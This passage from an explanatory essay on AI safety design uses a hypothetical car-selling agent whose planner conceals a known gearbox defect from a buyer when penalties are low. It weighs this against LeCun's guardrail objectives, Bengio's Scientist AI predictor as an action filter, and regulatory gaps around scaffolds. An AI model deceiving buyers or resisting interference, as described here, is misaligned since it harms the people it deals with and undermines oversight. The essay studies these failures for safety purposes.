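These judgements are also easier to check when they are in a planner. The seller's payoff function fits on two lines, so a reader can see that it leaves out the buyer's loss. An auditor can also test it on all 400 possible cases (with or without a defect, at ten prices and 20 values of *q*), whereas nobody could test a language model on every conversation it might have.

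A planner can also follow a hard limit. Raising the penalty reduces concealment but never rules it out. Even if P is 1,000, the agent will conceal the defect when *q* is below 0.2%. Before the planner compares payoffs, a developer could instead have it discard every plan that leaves a known defect undisclosed. P and *q* would then no longer matter. The limit would still depend on other parts of the agent to record the defect and check that the message discloses it.

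Yann LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) describes a system that estimates the state of the world, predicts the results of possible actions, and searches for the sequence of actions that best meets explicit objectives. The task objective measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and they apply to every predicted step. In the car sale, a guardrail could penalize the step where the buyer signs without knowing about the gearbox, even if the owner wants the sale. LeCun wants the system to be safe by design instead of through fine-tuning.

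*World Models* (LeCun, 2026) keeps this structure, with guardrail costs at each step of the plan. Brown University (2026), which hosted the lecture, reports that LeCun considers language models essentially a dead end. His design goes further than Cicero or MultiMind because a planner would make every decision.

The safety of such a system depends on details such as how its guardrails are implemented, which a diagram may not show. LeCun describes guardrails both as constraints and as costs to minimize along with the task's cost. If a guardrail is only another cost, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it, as with the seller's penalty.

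LeCun also notes that a system can plan for the average case or the worst case. If P is 5, concealing the defect is worth 5 on average, so a seller that plans for the average case conceals it. In the worst case, concealing is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so a seller that plans for that case discloses the defect. For any P between 2 and 10, whether the seller is honest depends on which case it plans for.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows how to write an objective that would make a highly capable system treat people well. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) divides the cost in LeCun's design into two parts. One is hard-wired and stands for basic needs such as pain, pleasure and hunger. The other, called the critic, learns to predict the hard-wired part's future values.

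Critics in AI safety argue that these needs would not make a system care about anyone else, and that avoiding hunger or pain would give it reasons to gather resources and resist interference. Developers could add a term for human well-being by training a network on people's ratings and then freezing it. But a planner searches for the highest score, including in situations where the score is wrong. If the network had learned from how happy buyers looked when they drove away, it would reward hiding the gearbox problem, and freezing it would preserve that mistake.

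The planner also relies on the learned critic, which is no easier to test exhaustively than any other neural network. An explicit objective therefore helps most with narrow tasks, such as choosing an offer from a short list, and much less in a system whose objective has to cover everything people care about.

Guardrails for current agents have a similar limit. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model as a world model to predict the risks of actions by agents that operate a computer. It concludes from its failures that a predictive guardrail is only as good as its reasoning and the safety policy someone has written for it.

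### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, has proposed separating prediction from goals altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduces a system called Scientist AI, which can check another AI's proposed actions and block those too likely to cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the part that makes the predictions.

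The training data distinguish facts from things people have said. If a seller writes that the gearbox is fine, the data record only that the seller wrote this on a certain date. The predictor can estimate the probability that the gearbox is failing, treating the seller's claim as evidence to explain. Its training rewards it for matching the evidence and never for what happens after someone uses a prediction. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could predict lies and schemes without acquiring goals of its own.

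Any goals the system needs go into the scaffold, as explicit code that people can audit. Before the scaffold releases an answer or takes an action, a guardrail compares the chance of harm if it goes ahead with the chance if it does nothing. The guardrail blocks the answer or action if the difference in log-odds is above a threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the agent does nothing and 2% if it sends a message. The difference is ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99), or about 0.7, so the guardrail would block the message at a threshold of 0.5 but not at a threshold of 1.

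Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if some assumptions hold. One is that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce, because causing serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Another is that nothing in the training favors those errors. The proof does not cover misuse of the predictor or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper also sets requirements for converting ordinary text into labeled statements but does not provide a finished method.

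The guarantee applies to the predictor, not to every agent built with it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, emphasizes that the system makes honest predictions without pursuing its own goals. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Bengio, the predictor's main near-term use would be as an independent filter on existing agents.

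An honest predictor would solve only part of the problem in the car seller case. It would give an unbiased estimate of *q*, but an accurate *q* is what led the seller to hide the defect from the inexperienced buyer. Someone would still have to decide that selling a car without disclosing a known defect counts as harm, and how much risk of that harm to allow. Bengio and colleagues' design puts those decisions in the scaffold, where people can inspect them.

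### What system cards and laws cover

A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model, usually at its release. Gringras reports that the scores for bias, sycophancy and truthfulness in these documents come from calling the model directly. Leading developers do test models in scaffolds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. But those results apply only to the scaffold that the developer used, not to a planner that another company adds months later.

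Meta built both Cicero's planner and its language model and published the details, so outsiders could work out how little weight Cicero gave to a promise. But when a car dealer adds a planner to another company's model, the model's developer may not know the planner exists.

Current rules do little to fill this gap. Gringras finds that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's evaluation guidance requires developers to repeat safety tests inside scaffolds or with different question formats. Gertler and colleagues found that Colorado's AI law does not prescribe a common record of the scaffold. State laws regulating frontier model developers would cover the dealer's planner only if they also imposed duties on whoever modifies or deploys a model. Otherwise, the dealer could set P at 5, and the agent would conceal the gearbox without contradicting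 anything in the model's system card.
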